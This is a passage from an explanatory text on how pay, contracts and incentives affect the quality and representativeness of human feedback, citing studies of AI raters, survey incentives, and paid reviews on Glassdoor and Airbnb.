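Some paid raters mislabel for reasons other than pay, and the job gives them the opportunity. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the models, and otherwise didn't concentrate and chose at random.

They doubted that it made much difference, and for an ordinary dataset they were probably right. In the landlord's deposit example, 73% of people prefer answer 1. If 5% of raters reversed every choice, its share of the votes would fall to 71%. If the same raters clicked at random, its share would fall to about 72%. Reversing choices does twice as much damage as guessing, but raters doing either would have to supply a large part of the labels to change the result.

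People also cheat when they aren't paid. Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deterring cheating in online environments*, found significant cheating among 632 people taking online exams, who wanted a good result rather than a fee, as well as among 2,378 Mechanical Turk workers. Chatbot users may also misrepresent themselves when it helps them, for instance by claiming to be a doctor to get a franker answer about a drug. A developer who used such claims to learn what doctors prefer would face the problem of rare groups again.

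Unpaid feedback avoids the most common reason to cheat, which is money. Few people will rent accounts or write programs to produce thousands of false thumbs-ups if they earn nothing for it. Those who do usually want to change the result, as when a company wants its model to climb a public ranking. Their false votes all push in the same direction, whereas someone who cheats for money may not care which answer wins. A developer also has less power over them, since it can dismiss a paid rater and withhold the fee, but a banned user can often open another free account.

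## How do the pay and contracts of AI training work affect the labels?

The vendors that supply raters, such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier, set the raters' pay or agree on it with the developer. Some vendors also use subcontractors. At least seven staffing firms supply workers to GlobalLogic, one of Google's vendors, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity. So the developer may know little about the terms under which raters produced its training labels.

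### What raters earn

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that vendors recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found that rate advertised for civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers almost 4,000 open roles that listed an hourly rate on vendors' public job boards on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate in mathematics and science was $90 an hour.

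Advertised rates vary widely between vendors. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median advertisement offered $300 an hour and Volga Partners' offered $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of the difference probably reflects different jobs, since a category as broad as law, medicine and finance can include both surgeons and bookkeepers.

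Generalists earn much less. Workers quoted in a Guardian article, which Casilli (2025) reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, said GlobalLogic's pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for more specialised "super raters". The 160 US workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey reported a median of $15. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data labellers in Kenya often make just a few dollars a day.

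Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. In the US survey, 26% of workers said they spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Someone who works the survey's median of 29 hours a week at the median pay of $15 an hour, and waits another eight hours unpaid, earns $11.76 an hour over the full 37 hours.

Even well-paid work can end without notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who work through Mercor, describes a writer called Katya who took a job writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria for a client whose name she never learned. The project stopped after two days, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. She then accepted another job from Mercor, signing on a Sunday evening with a training call 45 minutes later, and worked until she had to sleep. Her tasks included judging whether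 a chatbot had used the right tone with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Fear of losing the work gave her a reason to keep rating when she was exhausted, and a higher hourly rate would not have removed that reason.

### Why pay can stay low

An employer can keep pay low if few workers leave when pay is cut. Economists call this power monopsony and measure it by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in the number of workers when pay changes by 1%. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated this elasticity for Mechanical Turk in two ways.

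The researchers examined how quickly workers took about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. Because well-paid tasks may also be longer or duller, they trained a model to predict each batch's pay, and how long it would stay up, from its description, size, time limit and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared sooner than predicted, but 10% more pay shortened the time they stayed up by only about 0.8%.

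The team also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. In one, researchers offered 1,800 workers 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify a product review, without showing them what others could earn. Of the 600 workers offered each rate, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1. At that elasticity, a client who halved the pay would lose only about 7% of its workers.

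Workers on Mechanical Turk had many clients to choose from, but they couldn't sort tasks by actual hourly pay, and tasks differed in how enjoyable they were and how reliably the client paid. In the working-paper version, Dube and colleagues calculated that workers received less than 20% of the value they produced. The estimate assumes that clients use all their power to hold down pay, and some don't. The Russell Sage Foundation, for example, set a minimum wage for crowd work in research it funds.

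The number of workers who stay is a poor measure of the quality of their labels. The 7% who leave may be those with the best alternatives, who could also be the best raters. The experiments on pay and accuracy in earlier sections mostly compared workers who had already accepted a task, so they would not measure the effect of losing these workers.

These estimates come from very small tasks done about a decade ago. They are a better guide to generalists than to specialists such as practising lawyers, who can earn good money elsewhere, which is presumably why vendors advertise hundreds of dollars an hour. Many generalists have few other options, and a quarter of the workers in the US survey relied on public assistance.

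### What each contract rewards

In its published guidance, Mercor advises developers to pay raters by the hour, at least at the start. This suits Mercor's business, because the company takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn. Mercor admits that hourly pay can tempt vendors to recommend overqualified people and gives raters no reason to work quickly. But it argues that paying per task is worse because raters hurry and avoid hard tasks. The planet-hunting experiment supports the claim that raters hurry when paid per task.

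Suppose half the pairs in a project take five minutes to judge carefully and the other half take 15. A developer could pay $24 an hour or $4 a label, which cost the same if raters judge equal numbers of the short and long pairs. The table shows what a rater would earn per hour, assuming that a reviewer accepts 90% of careful labels and 60% of labels made by skimming.

| Contract | Easy pairs, careful | Hard pairs, careful | Hard pairs, skimmed in 5 minutes |
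|---|---|---|---|
| $24 an hour | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| $4 per label | $48 | $16 | $48 |
| $4 per accepted label | $43 | $14 | $29 |
| $24 an hour, at most 10 minutes paid per label | $24 | $16 | $24 |

Under the piece rate, careful work on hard pairs pays a third as much per hour as work on easy ones. If raters can skip pairs, the developer will get few labels on hard questions, where they would probably help the reward model most. If raters can't skip, they have a reason to skim. The developer could pay more for hard pairs, but Mercor warns that difficulty is hard to judge and that raters will dispute the ratings. Instructions also change often, and each change affects how long a label takes and what it should cost.

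Paying only for accepted labels makes skimming less profitable, but in this example skimming still pays twice as much as careful reading. The reviewer would have to reject more than 70% of skimmed labels before careful reading paid more. This is hard with preference labels, because even someone who clicks at random will match the reviewer's choice about half the time. Raters also have a reason to report what they think the reviewer would choose, much as they would under a bonus for agreeing with one another. A single reviewer's taste may be easier to learn than that of a changing group of other raters.

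Some developers and vendors pay by the hour but limit the paid time for each task, which works like a piece rate when a task takes longer than the limit. A rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they got five minutes' pay to check a video for rule-breaking, even if the video lasted three hours. A former Outlier worker said that a task expired and paid nothing if it ran past its time limit. The same worker had two hours to provoke a bad answer from a model and earned nothing if they failed. Someone near the end of those two hours has a reason to count a doubtful answer as bad, which could make the model look less safe than it is.

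Vendors can also offer raters bonuses for working a minimum number of hours a week. These bonuses help a developer meet deadlines, but they reward raters for being at the computer even if they have stopped concentrating.

### Hourly and per-item pay at IBM

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. Seven worked inside IBM for an hourly wage, and 40 worked for an outside company that paid them for each accepted conversation. Both groups wrote conversations to test a chatbot that answers questions from documents. They asked questions, found passages that supported the answers, and corrected the answers where necessary.

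| | Internal, hourly pay | External, pay per accepted conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Answers corrected | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different passages used | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Minutes per conversation | 60–75 | 30–45 |
| Share accepted in IBM's review | 87% | 69% |

The outside company had rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations before IBM's review. One would expect these results from the two contracts. Both groups spent roughly nine minutes on each question, so the external annotators seem to have saved time mostly by writing shorter conversations. They also corrected a smaller share of the answers, about 71% compared with 92%.

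But the groups differed in much more than pay. The internal annotators could message and meet the researchers, while the external ones had to go through an intermediary. Six of the seven internal annotators were over 60, and five had at least five years' experience, whereas 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. Internal annotators also did the reviewing and may have preferred their own group's work.

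A pilot suggests that contact with the researchers mattered. Both groups at first wrote similar conversations, with about four questions and one or two corrected answers. The researchers then asked for harder conversations, explaining the change to the internal group in online meetings but sending the external group revised instructions. The large gap appeared only after that. Pay may still have contributed, because a fee per conversation makes long, difficult conversations less worthwhile. The study can't separate the two explanations. Writing conversations also gives people more ways to cut corners than choosing between two answers does.

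### What raters say about the work

Hourly pay helps careful raters only if managers give them enough time. One GlobalLogic rater, quoted in the article Casilli reprinted, said her time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15 about six months after she started. She had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Two answers of that length take about four minutes to read, so the time left for checking and rating fell from about 26 minutes to 11. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said supervisors first told her to put quality before quantity, but two months later told her to "just get the numbers done".

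Many workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey described similar pressure. Of the 69% who had target times, more than half said the targets were often too short for accurate work. About 46% said that, at least several times a week, they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be over-represented.

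Only 14% said it was completely clear how their employer judged their work. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders became more careful because they were uncertain about the target, but they knew what counted as a spelling mistake. A rater who doesn't know whether a vendor is measuring speed, agreement or accuracy can't tell what to improve.

Almost a third of the workers had been suspended, usually without pay. The threat of suspension can encourage careful work, but only if careless workers are more likely to be suspended. One former Outlier worker got no specific explanation for a three-month suspension and believed an automated system had made a mistake. Another worker, who had a PhD, said the employer let people go at random, however well they worked.

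More than half of the workers also said they weren't paid for taking qualification tests, and 26% said they weren't paid for training. One rater said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay. Raters who have to study the guidelines in their own time have a reason to study them less.

Two practices could affect labels more directly. When GlobalLogic's raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and one rater said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Collecting several labels for a pair reduces random noise only if raters judge it independently. If one gives in to the other, the developer gets the same opinion twice and may mistake the agreement for accuracy. In late 2024, Google told contractors on its Gemini chatbot to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood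 and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. If the note gets separated from the rating, anyone using the rating can't tell that it was partly a guess.

This evidence describes working conditions but doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because neither the survey nor the news reports compared raters' labels with correct ones, or labels made in 15 minutes with labels made in 30. Google also says its raters' judgements help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. A developer could learn far more about the effect of time pressure by randomly giving some raters longer limits and comparing their answers to clear golden questions with those of other raters.

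### Should companies pay users for their data?

Users who correct a chatbot's answers do so without a contract or pay. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that companies should pay people for the data they produce. They object to companies treating data as capital, meaning a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it. Two members of the team, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, had already promoted such payments in books.

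Their argument is partly about fairness, but they also claim that payment would improve the data. Companies usually don't pay the people with the most expertise and context for sharing it. They pay outsiders with little context to label the data, or collect unpaid feedback from users as part of a service. A lawyer who corrects a chatbot's advice during a real dispute over a deposit may know facts about the case that a lawyer hired to judge an invented dispute would lack. Vendors already pay the hired lawyer for expertise, but the lawyer with the real case is still unpaid.

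Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues would like to pay people according to how much their data improves a model, though they acknowledge this improvement is hard to calculate. A flat fee would be simpler but could make the data worse. If Meta had paid users a cent for every heart they gave its chatbot's messages, many would probably have given one to every message.

Some of the team's own evidence also counts against the claim that payment would bring in much more data. Microsoft gave people loyalty points for using its search engine, Bing, and the number of searches by active users responded even less to pay than work on Mechanical Turk did. The team takes this as a sign of Microsoft's power over its users. But if users barely respond to payment, paying them would mostly transfer money without producing much more data. It might still improve the data's quality, which the number of searches doesn't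 measure. Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft, and the team notes that the company might benefit if users saw themselves as producers.

Another objection is that clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down is not really work. Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, agrees that most data contributions lack the effort and personal importance people associate with work. He thinks this explains why the proposal seems odd but doesn't refute it. Labour law protects workers largely because they have little bargaining power against an employer, and users are in a similar position with a platform they can't easily leave. Jonker therefore supports exploring rules that would let users form data unions and strike by withholding their data. Because this argument is about bargaining power, it would hold even if paying users didn't improve their feedback.

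## Does paying survey respondents make the sample more representative?

Paying users for feedback could change who gives it as well as how much they give. Survey researchers have long worried about who answers, because many people ignore their invitations. *Are Incentive Effects on Response Rates and Nonresponse Bias … Generalizable to Germany?* (Pforr, Blohm and colleagues, 2015) lists response rates for seven large German surveys. The highest was 53%, in a survey that paid each participant €50. The others ranged from 28% to 43%.

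### Why a higher response rate can mean more bias

If people ignored invitations at random, the ones who answered would still represent everyone else. The trouble comes when people who answer differ from people who don't, and the resulting error is called nonresponse bias. For an average or a percentage,

bias = share who don't answer × (figure for those who answer − figure for those who don't)

The result is the gap between the survey's figure and the true figure for everyone invited. Suppose a city asks 1,000 tenants whether they have ever had trouble getting a deposit back, and 290 of them have. Tenants with a grievance are keener to reply, so the survey exaggerates the problem. The city then offers $10, and 200 more tenants reply:

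| Offer | Replies | Had trouble, among those who reply | Had trouble, among the silent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 50% | 20% | 0.7 × 30 = 21 points |
| $10, attracting mostly tenants without a grievance | 500 | 38% | 20% | 0.5 × 18 = 9 points |
| $10, attracting mostly tenants with a grievance | 500 | 54% | 4% | 0.5 × 50 = 25 points |

The payment raises the response rate from 30% to 50% in both cases, but the bias gets worse in the last row. That could happen if poorer tenants, who need the $10 most, are also the ones whose landlords keep deposits.

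### Whom money brings in

*Incentives in surveys* (Lipps, Herzing and colleagues, 2019), a guide from a Swiss research centre, says that people answer surveys because they want to help, because the topic interests them, or because they get something for it. The importance of these reasons varies from person to person, and *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) builds a theory on that variation. Each feature of a request, such as its topic, length or payment, makes a person more or less likely to answer. The size of this effect is the feature's leverage. A feature also matters more when the request makes it prominent, and this prominence is its saliency.

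A tenant who lost a deposit may answer because of the topic, while one who never had any trouble may need the $10. On this theory, money matters most to people who have no other reason to answer. Groves and colleagues found that money made less difference to people already active in their community. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* also predicts that people interested in a topic should answer more readily than others, but that payment should narrow the gap.

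*Incentive Impact on Data Quality, Sample Composition, and Respondents' Topic Interest* (Soszynski, 2024) found signs that unpaid surveys attract people who are more interested in the topic. Customers of American utilities received an email asking about the reports they got on their energy use. Offering a $5 gift card raised the response rate from 0.9% to 3.0%. Of the customers who responded without being offered a card, 71% said they read every report, compared with 57% of those who were offered one. The unpaid group was also older and more likely to expect energy shortages (69% compared with 55%).

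Soszynski sent the unpaid invitations first rather than assigning the offers at random. Only the differences in age and in worry about shortages remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. About 78% of both groups were satisfied with the reports, so a sample can lean toward enthusiasts on one question but not on another. Even with the gift card, 97% of customers didn't respond, so there could be a large bias that neither group's answers would reveal.

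### Evidence on who joins

Most studies find that payment changes the make-up of a sample slightly or not at all. Lipps and colleagues take this conclusion from *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (Singer and Ye, 2013), which reviewed research published since 2002. A 1999 review found three studies in which payment drew in under-represented groups and five in which it made no difference to the sample.

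The German experiments fit this pattern. Payment usually raised response rates, sometimes by a lot. In a survey on health and ageing, 27% of households took part without payment, compared with 38% of those given €10 in advance, 41% of those given €20 and 54% of those given €40. That survey had no data on the make-up of its samples. Where Pforr and colleagues could compare people recruited with different incentives, they found no significant differences in age or sex in the first round of interviews.

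Two samples can match on age and sex but still differ greatly on what the survey is about, such as the share of people who have lost a deposit. The team also compared the groups with each other and not with the population, so where the samples did differ, it couldn't tell which was more representative.

Stanley, Roycroft and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Incentives on Completion Rates, Data Quality, and Nonresponse Bias*, did have an outside benchmark. They studied an American survey on flu vaccination that used a web panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys online. In 2015, everyone got the equivalent of $1. In 2016, the organisers raised this to $5 for six ethnic minority groups that had been slow to answer. The completion rate in these groups rose from 39.7% to 48.7%. It also rose by about two points in the groups that stayed on $1, so the higher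 payment probably accounts for about seven of the nine points.

The effect on the sample was mixed. Households with incomes under $35,000 fell from 40.2% of respondents before the raise to 34.7% after it, compared with 28.8% in official figures. That brought the sample closer to the population on income, although Stanley and colleagues write that the larger payment made a skewed income distribution worse. The sample became less representative on education, as people who hadn't finished high school fell from 17.8% to 14.8% of respondents, compared with a true figure of 21.5%. The share who had a flu vaccination or planned one rose from 47.4% to 53.2%, but it's impossible to tell how much of that was a real change between the two years. The organisers hadn't chosen the groups at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

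Payment can help when a developer knows which group is missing from the sample. *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias in Population Health Research* (Atchison, Gilby and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in an English programme that asked random samples of people to fill in a web questionnaire and return a swab for COVID-19 testing. Promising money for the swab raised the response most among younger people. The team suggests paying selectively, which costs less than paying everyone but means that people get different amounts for the same work.

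### When more pay made the bias worse

In the most informative study, *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues worked with Norway's statistics office on a survey about how the COVID-19 lockdown affected work. The office invited a random sample of adults, varied the payment at random, and linked the survey to official records on everyone it had invited, so the researchers could also check the people who didn't respond.

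Participants had substantially different employment outcomes from non-participants, and adjusting for background characteristics barely narrowed the gap. Higher payments brought in more people, but they were even less like the non-participants than the people who had answered for less money. The bias therefore grew as the response rate rose, as in the last row of the tenant example.

Reminder emails shifted the sample in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of non-participants: people who saw the invitation but declined because the payment was too low, and people who never saw it but might have taken part if they had. Higher payments recruit more of the first group, while reminders recruit more of the second. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so recruiting more of only one could make the sample less representative. Chatbot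 users may divide similarly into those who ignore the feedback button and those who never notice it.

Randomly varying the payment can also test for bias. Suppose a developer randomly offers some users $1 for their opinion and others $5. The two groups start out alike, so if their average answers differ, the people who respond at $5 probably hold different opinions from those who respond at $1, and at least one sample is biased. But the larger payment could also have changed what people said rather than who responded. Matching answers don't prove that the samples are unbiased either, because some people won't respond at either price. The Norwegian team could check its results against official records, but no such records exist for opinions about a chatbot.

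### Money in advance or on completion

A survey can promise money to people who finish, or send it with the invitation and let them keep it whether they answer or not. Prepaid money usually works better, even though someone who cared only about money would keep it and not answer. Lipps and colleagues attribute this to the wish to return a favour. In one of the German experiments, 44.9% of households took part when the letter included €5, compared with 36.2% when it promised €10.

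Prepaying €5 to every household cost about €11 for each one that answered, compared with €10 under the promise, but it left interviewers with fewer reluctant households to chase. Cheques can reduce the amount spent on non-respondents, many of whom never cash them. In Swiss data that Lipps and colleagues cite, 83% of respondents cashed theirs but only 13% of non-respondents did.

Prepaying respondents doesn't necessarily make the sample more representative. Lipps and colleagues cite one study in which prepayment made the sample less representative by sex, apparently because it raised the response rate more among women, who already answer more surveys than men.

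The form of payment matters too. In a review of mail surveys, money raised response rates by 19 percentage points and other gifts by eight. In *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive*, Yan, Arrue and Cantor (2026) compared cash with Amazon gift cards among 1,327 registered voters in two American states who had already answered at least one of the team's web surveys. Everyone was due at least $10 for finishing. The team also randomly gave some people $5 at the start, and others $2 at the start and $3 more if they hadn't answered after about two weeks.

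| Advance payment | Had answered before any second payment | Answered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| $5 gift card | 48% | 68% |
| $5 cash | 54% | 69% |
| $2 gift card, then $3 | 50% | 68% |
| $2 cash, then $3 | 60% | 79% |

Paying $2 in cash and then another $3 later did best and had the lowest cost per completed survey. But over half of that group's ten-point lead over the $5 cash group existed before anyone had received the extra $3. Since $2 is unlikely to persuade more people than $5, some of the lead may be due to chance.

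When Yan and colleagues asked people which kind of payment they preferred, half chose an Amazon gift card and only 7% chose cash in the post. Yet cash was better at getting people to answer, so stated preferences are a poor guide to which payment will work. The team suspects that people notice a banknote in a letter more readily than a code in an email.

The team also used people's answers from the first survey to estimate the bias in the fourth. Splitting the payment reduced the average bias when people were paid in cash and increased it when they were paid in gift cards. The biases were small in every group, at most about five percentage points. The statistical test treated 24 answers from the same people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

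### Do paid respondents answer differently?

People who answer only for the money might skip questions or answer without thinking. *Beyond Response Rates* (Medway, 2012), a doctoral dissertation, tested this in an American telephone survey by sending some people $5 in advance. Those who were sent the money skipped fewer questions and finished sooner than the others, but differed little on other measures of effort, such as the length of their answers to open questions. They may have finished sooner because they hurried or because they hesitated less.

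Other studies found similar results. *Incentives in random digit dial telephone surveys* (2007) describes earlier American experiments in which paying respondents $5 in advance did not increase the number of questions they skipped and may have reduced it. Of 13 studies of answer quality in the 1999 review, six found that payment improved it and seven found no difference. In Soszynski's survey, paid customers gave the same rating to every item in 18.9% of the grids they saw, compared with 22.3% for unpaid customers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

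Medway also mailed a questionnaire to registered voters, again with $5 for some of them. The paid group admitted more often to highly undesirable attitudes and behaviour. The money may have made people more candid, or it may have brought in people with more to admit.

Official records helped to separate these explanations for voting. Medway used them to check whether people had voted in three past elections, including people who never returned the questionnaire. With the payment, the mix of voters and non-voters who took part tended to be closer to the true mix, but their answers about voting tended to be less accurate. This could happen if money attracts non-voters and some of them then claim to have voted. Neither tendency was generally statistically significant, and Medway concludes that prepaid money adds very little measurement error (error in the answers themselves). Still, checking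 only who took part would not reveal any loss of accuracy in the answers.

### Paying the same people again

In a panel, payment has to keep people as well as attract them. A German family survey tested €10 vouchers over three rounds of interviews in four cities. About 41% of people joined with or without a voucher. The vouchers did help to keep people in the third round, when 88 to 90% of the remaining participants returned with a voucher and 78% without. By then, however, women made up 58 to 59% of the groups that got vouchers and 46% of the group that didn't. If about half of the people originally invited were women, the group without vouchers ended up closer to the balance among those invited.

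Lower pay doesn't always make people leave a panel. In another German survey, one group was promised €5 per household and €10 per person in the first year, then only €5 per person in the second. In that group, 76% came back, compared with 71% of a group that had been on the lower rate throughout. These figures measure only whether people returned, not how carefully they answered, and Yin and colleagues' crowd workers became less accurate when their bonus fell. Extra cash also made no difference to participation among households that had been in the German survey for many years. About 89% of them took part either way.

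Such high rates can be misleading because they leave out everyone who refused at the start. Yan and colleagues first invited 8,000 voters, of whom 1,412 completed the first survey. The fourth survey had 941 respondents, who were 71% of those invited back but only 12% of the original 8,000. The team measured bias by comparing later respondents with the people who had answered the first survey, so the small bias it found doesn't show how well the panel represented voters in general.

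Regular participants also get practice. Stanley and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison of 20 American web panels in which a third of respondents said they had taken ten or more surveys in the previous 30 days. These people may understand the questions better, but they may also learn which answers lead to more questions and avoid giving them. Someone who says they saw a doctor this year, for example, may then have to say what kind. *Effects of increasing the incentive size in a longitudinal study* reports some evidence that higher pay made people less likely to skip questions or give answers that shortened the interview.

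Panels also differ in how people join. The organisers of a randomly recruited panel choose whom to invite, so they can count the refusals. In a volunteer panel, people sign themselves up, often for the money, and self-sign-up also makes it easier for cheats to join. The organisers of a volunteer panel can't tell what share of the population failed to answer, so the first term of the bias formula is unknown. The second is unknown too, unless they have outside data to compare with. A vendor's standing pool of paid raters is usually closer to a volunteer panel. Even if 95% of its raters finish every batch, that figure leaves out everyone who never applied.

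## Does paying for reviews make them more balanced or more flattering?

Like members of a volunteer panel, online reviewers choose to take part, but they usually aren't paid. The same is true of the few chatbot users who give organic feedback, and they also choose which answers to react to. Li (2010) reports in *Reputation, Trust, and Rebates* that even at online auctions, where traders depend on each other's ratings, only half of buyers leave feedback, and nearly all of it is positive. Other customers read reviews, unlike the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that chatbot users give. But researchers have tested the effect of paying for reviews, once in an experiment with more than 650,000 holiday rentals.

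### Missing opinions in the middle

People who loved or hated something are keener to say so than people who found it acceptable. Extremity bias is the resulting surplus of very good and very bad opinions among volunteered ratings. It is a kind of nonresponse bias. Suppose 1,000 people eat at a restaurant:

| Opinion | Diners | Share who write a review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 200 | 20% | 40 |
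| 4 stars | 350 | 2% | 7 |
| 3 stars | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 2 stars | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 star | 50 | 20% | 10 |

A quarter of the diners hold an extreme opinion, but they write nearly three-quarters of the reviews. The average rating rises from 3.55 to 3.91 because the delighted diners outnumber the furious ones. If the two groups were the same size, the average might hardly move, and a reader who looked only at the average would miss that extreme opinions were overrepresented.

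Real ratings of books, films and doctors often look like the last column, with many top marks, some bottom marks and little in between. Hu and colleagues compared Amazon's ratings of a music CD with ratings from people who were required to review it, and found that the required ratings clustered around the middle. Payment might have a similar effect if it persuades people with moderate opinions to leave reviews.

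### Glassdoor's "give to get" rule

Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, rewards reviewers with access to its content instead of money. A first-time visitor who has looked at three items, such as salaries or reviews, must submit a review to see more. The reward is the same whatever the review says. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, first released in 2018) compared reviews people wrote after encountering this rule with the rest, using 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016.

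Of the reviews written under the rule, 6.4% gave one star and 26.2% gave five, compared with 8.3% and 30.9% of the unprompted reviews. After the team adjusted for the reviewer's age, sex, education and other characteristics, the unprompted reviews were still more extreme, but their average was only 0.035 stars higher.

Such a small difference can still change a ranking when industries have similar ratings. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the reviews written under the rule, but below it in the others. Investment banking and insurance also swapped places. A graduate choosing between these industries could get different advice depending on which reviews they read.

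The moderate reviews may not have been more accurate. Someone who only wants to see a salary can click three or four stars without much thought, which would also produce fewer extreme ratings. The "voluntary" group wasn't purely voluntary, since some of its members had met the rule on an earlier visit and returned later to write. Employers may also encourage happy staff to post.

An earlier analysis by Glassdoor's own economist, *Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017), also found fewer extreme ratings under the rule, but the rule reduced one-star reviews more than five-star ones. That would raise the average slightly, whereas in the later study the reviews written under the rule had the lower average. Both studies support the claim that the rule draws in moderate ratings, but their results differ on whether unprompted reviews lean positive or negative.

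### Comparing paid reviews with required ones

To find out what people would say if everyone left a review, Marinescu and colleagues ran an experiment with 639 Mechanical Turk workers who also had another job. All were due 20 cents for a short study. Half could choose whether to rate their main employer, and the other half had to do so or lose their pay. No one in the second group refused, so their ratings provide a benchmark free of self-selection. The team also randomly offered some people an extra 5 or 15 cents for the review and showed others a message about its value to job seekers.

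| Extra reason to review | Share who reviewed when free to refuse | Average rating when free to refuse | Average rating when required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 3.45 | 4.02 |
| 5 cents | about the same | 3.73 | 4.04 |
| 15 cents | 84% | 3.72 | 4.02 |
| Message that reviews help people choose jobs | 82% | 4.07 | 3.69 |

People who chose to review without any added incentive rated more than half a star below the benchmark. When people were offered 15 cents, the gap shrank to 0.30 stars and was no longer statistically significant. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the payment reduced the bias.

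The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Each group had only about 50 people, so the change in the gap could be chance. If two-thirds of people reviewed and averaged 3.45 stars, the third who declined would have had to average about 5.2 stars on a five-star scale to bring the whole group up to the benchmark of 4.02. So the original gap must be partly luck, unless people rate their employers differently when they are free to refuse. It is also puzzling that the 5-cent offer moved the average as much as the 15-cent offer did without attracting more reviewers.

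The last column is more useful for judging flattery. Everyone in it had to leave a review, so payment could not affect who reviewed, only what they said. Ratings were almost identical with no bonus, a 5-cent bonus and a 15-cent bonus. The groups are too small to rule out a shift of a third of a star, but there is no sign that small bonuses from a researcher led people to rate their employer more favorably.

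The message seems to have changed both how people rated their employers and who chose to leave a rating. Ratings from people who were required to give one fell by a third of a star, perhaps because they didn't want to lead a stranger into a bad job, though the drop was only borderline significant. Among people who could refuse, the message apparently attracted more satisfied employees, which raised the average back to the benchmark. Adding "your feedback helps other users" to a thumbs button might likewise change both who clicks and how they judge, and the average could still look right if the two effects offset each other.

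### Airbnb's $25 coupon

Airbnb tested payment on a much larger scale between 2014 and 2016. Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed the results in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* Both had worked for Airbnb and held its stock. The experiment covered rental listings that had received guests but no reviews. If a guest hadn't left a review within eight or nine days of leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review, good or bad.

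The coupon raised the share of these guests who left a review from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41. Five-star reviews dropped from 62.9% to 58.0% of the total, while the shares of two-, three- and four-star reviews all rose. If the coupon didn't affect people who would have reviewed anyway, only about 49% of the extra reviewers gave five stars. Many of them had apparently found their stay fine but not worth writing about.

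Fradkin and Holtz found that the coupon hadn't simply attracted harsher critics, judging by how often these guests had given five stars on earlier trips. But the guests had taken shorter and cheaper trips, as one would expect of people motivated by $25. The coupon improved the sample but didn't make it representative, because most guests still didn't review, and those who had complained to Airbnb were less likely to review than the rest, even with the coupon.

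The paid reviews were also flattering in one respect. Fradkin and Holtz found that paid reviews corresponded to worse stays than unpaid reviews with the same number of stars. Payment lowered the average rating by bringing in reviews from guests who were less impressed, but those guests still seem to have rated their stays generously.

### Better feedback that changed nothing

Airbnb wanted the extra reviews to help guests choose. Over the next 120 days, a listing that got a review because of the coupon received about 7% more views and 9% more bookings. But the bookings were shorter, and Fradkin and Holtz detected no gain in nights sold or revenue. They estimate the scheme cost around $250,000.

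Guests didn't end up with better rentals either. Complaints stayed the same, and guests at listings in the coupon group later spent slightly fewer nights on Airbnb than guests at the other listings. One possible reason is that generous paid reviews made some mediocre places look better than they were.

The reviews made little difference partly because most listings would soon have received one anyway. The typical wait for a first review was only six days shorter in the coupon group. Airbnb also hid star ratings until a listing had three, then rounded the average to the nearest half star. A listing rated 5, 5 and 4 averages 4.67, and one rated 5, 4 and 4 averages 4.33, but guests saw 4.5 for both. A flat that is already full also can't sell more nights, however good its reviews are.

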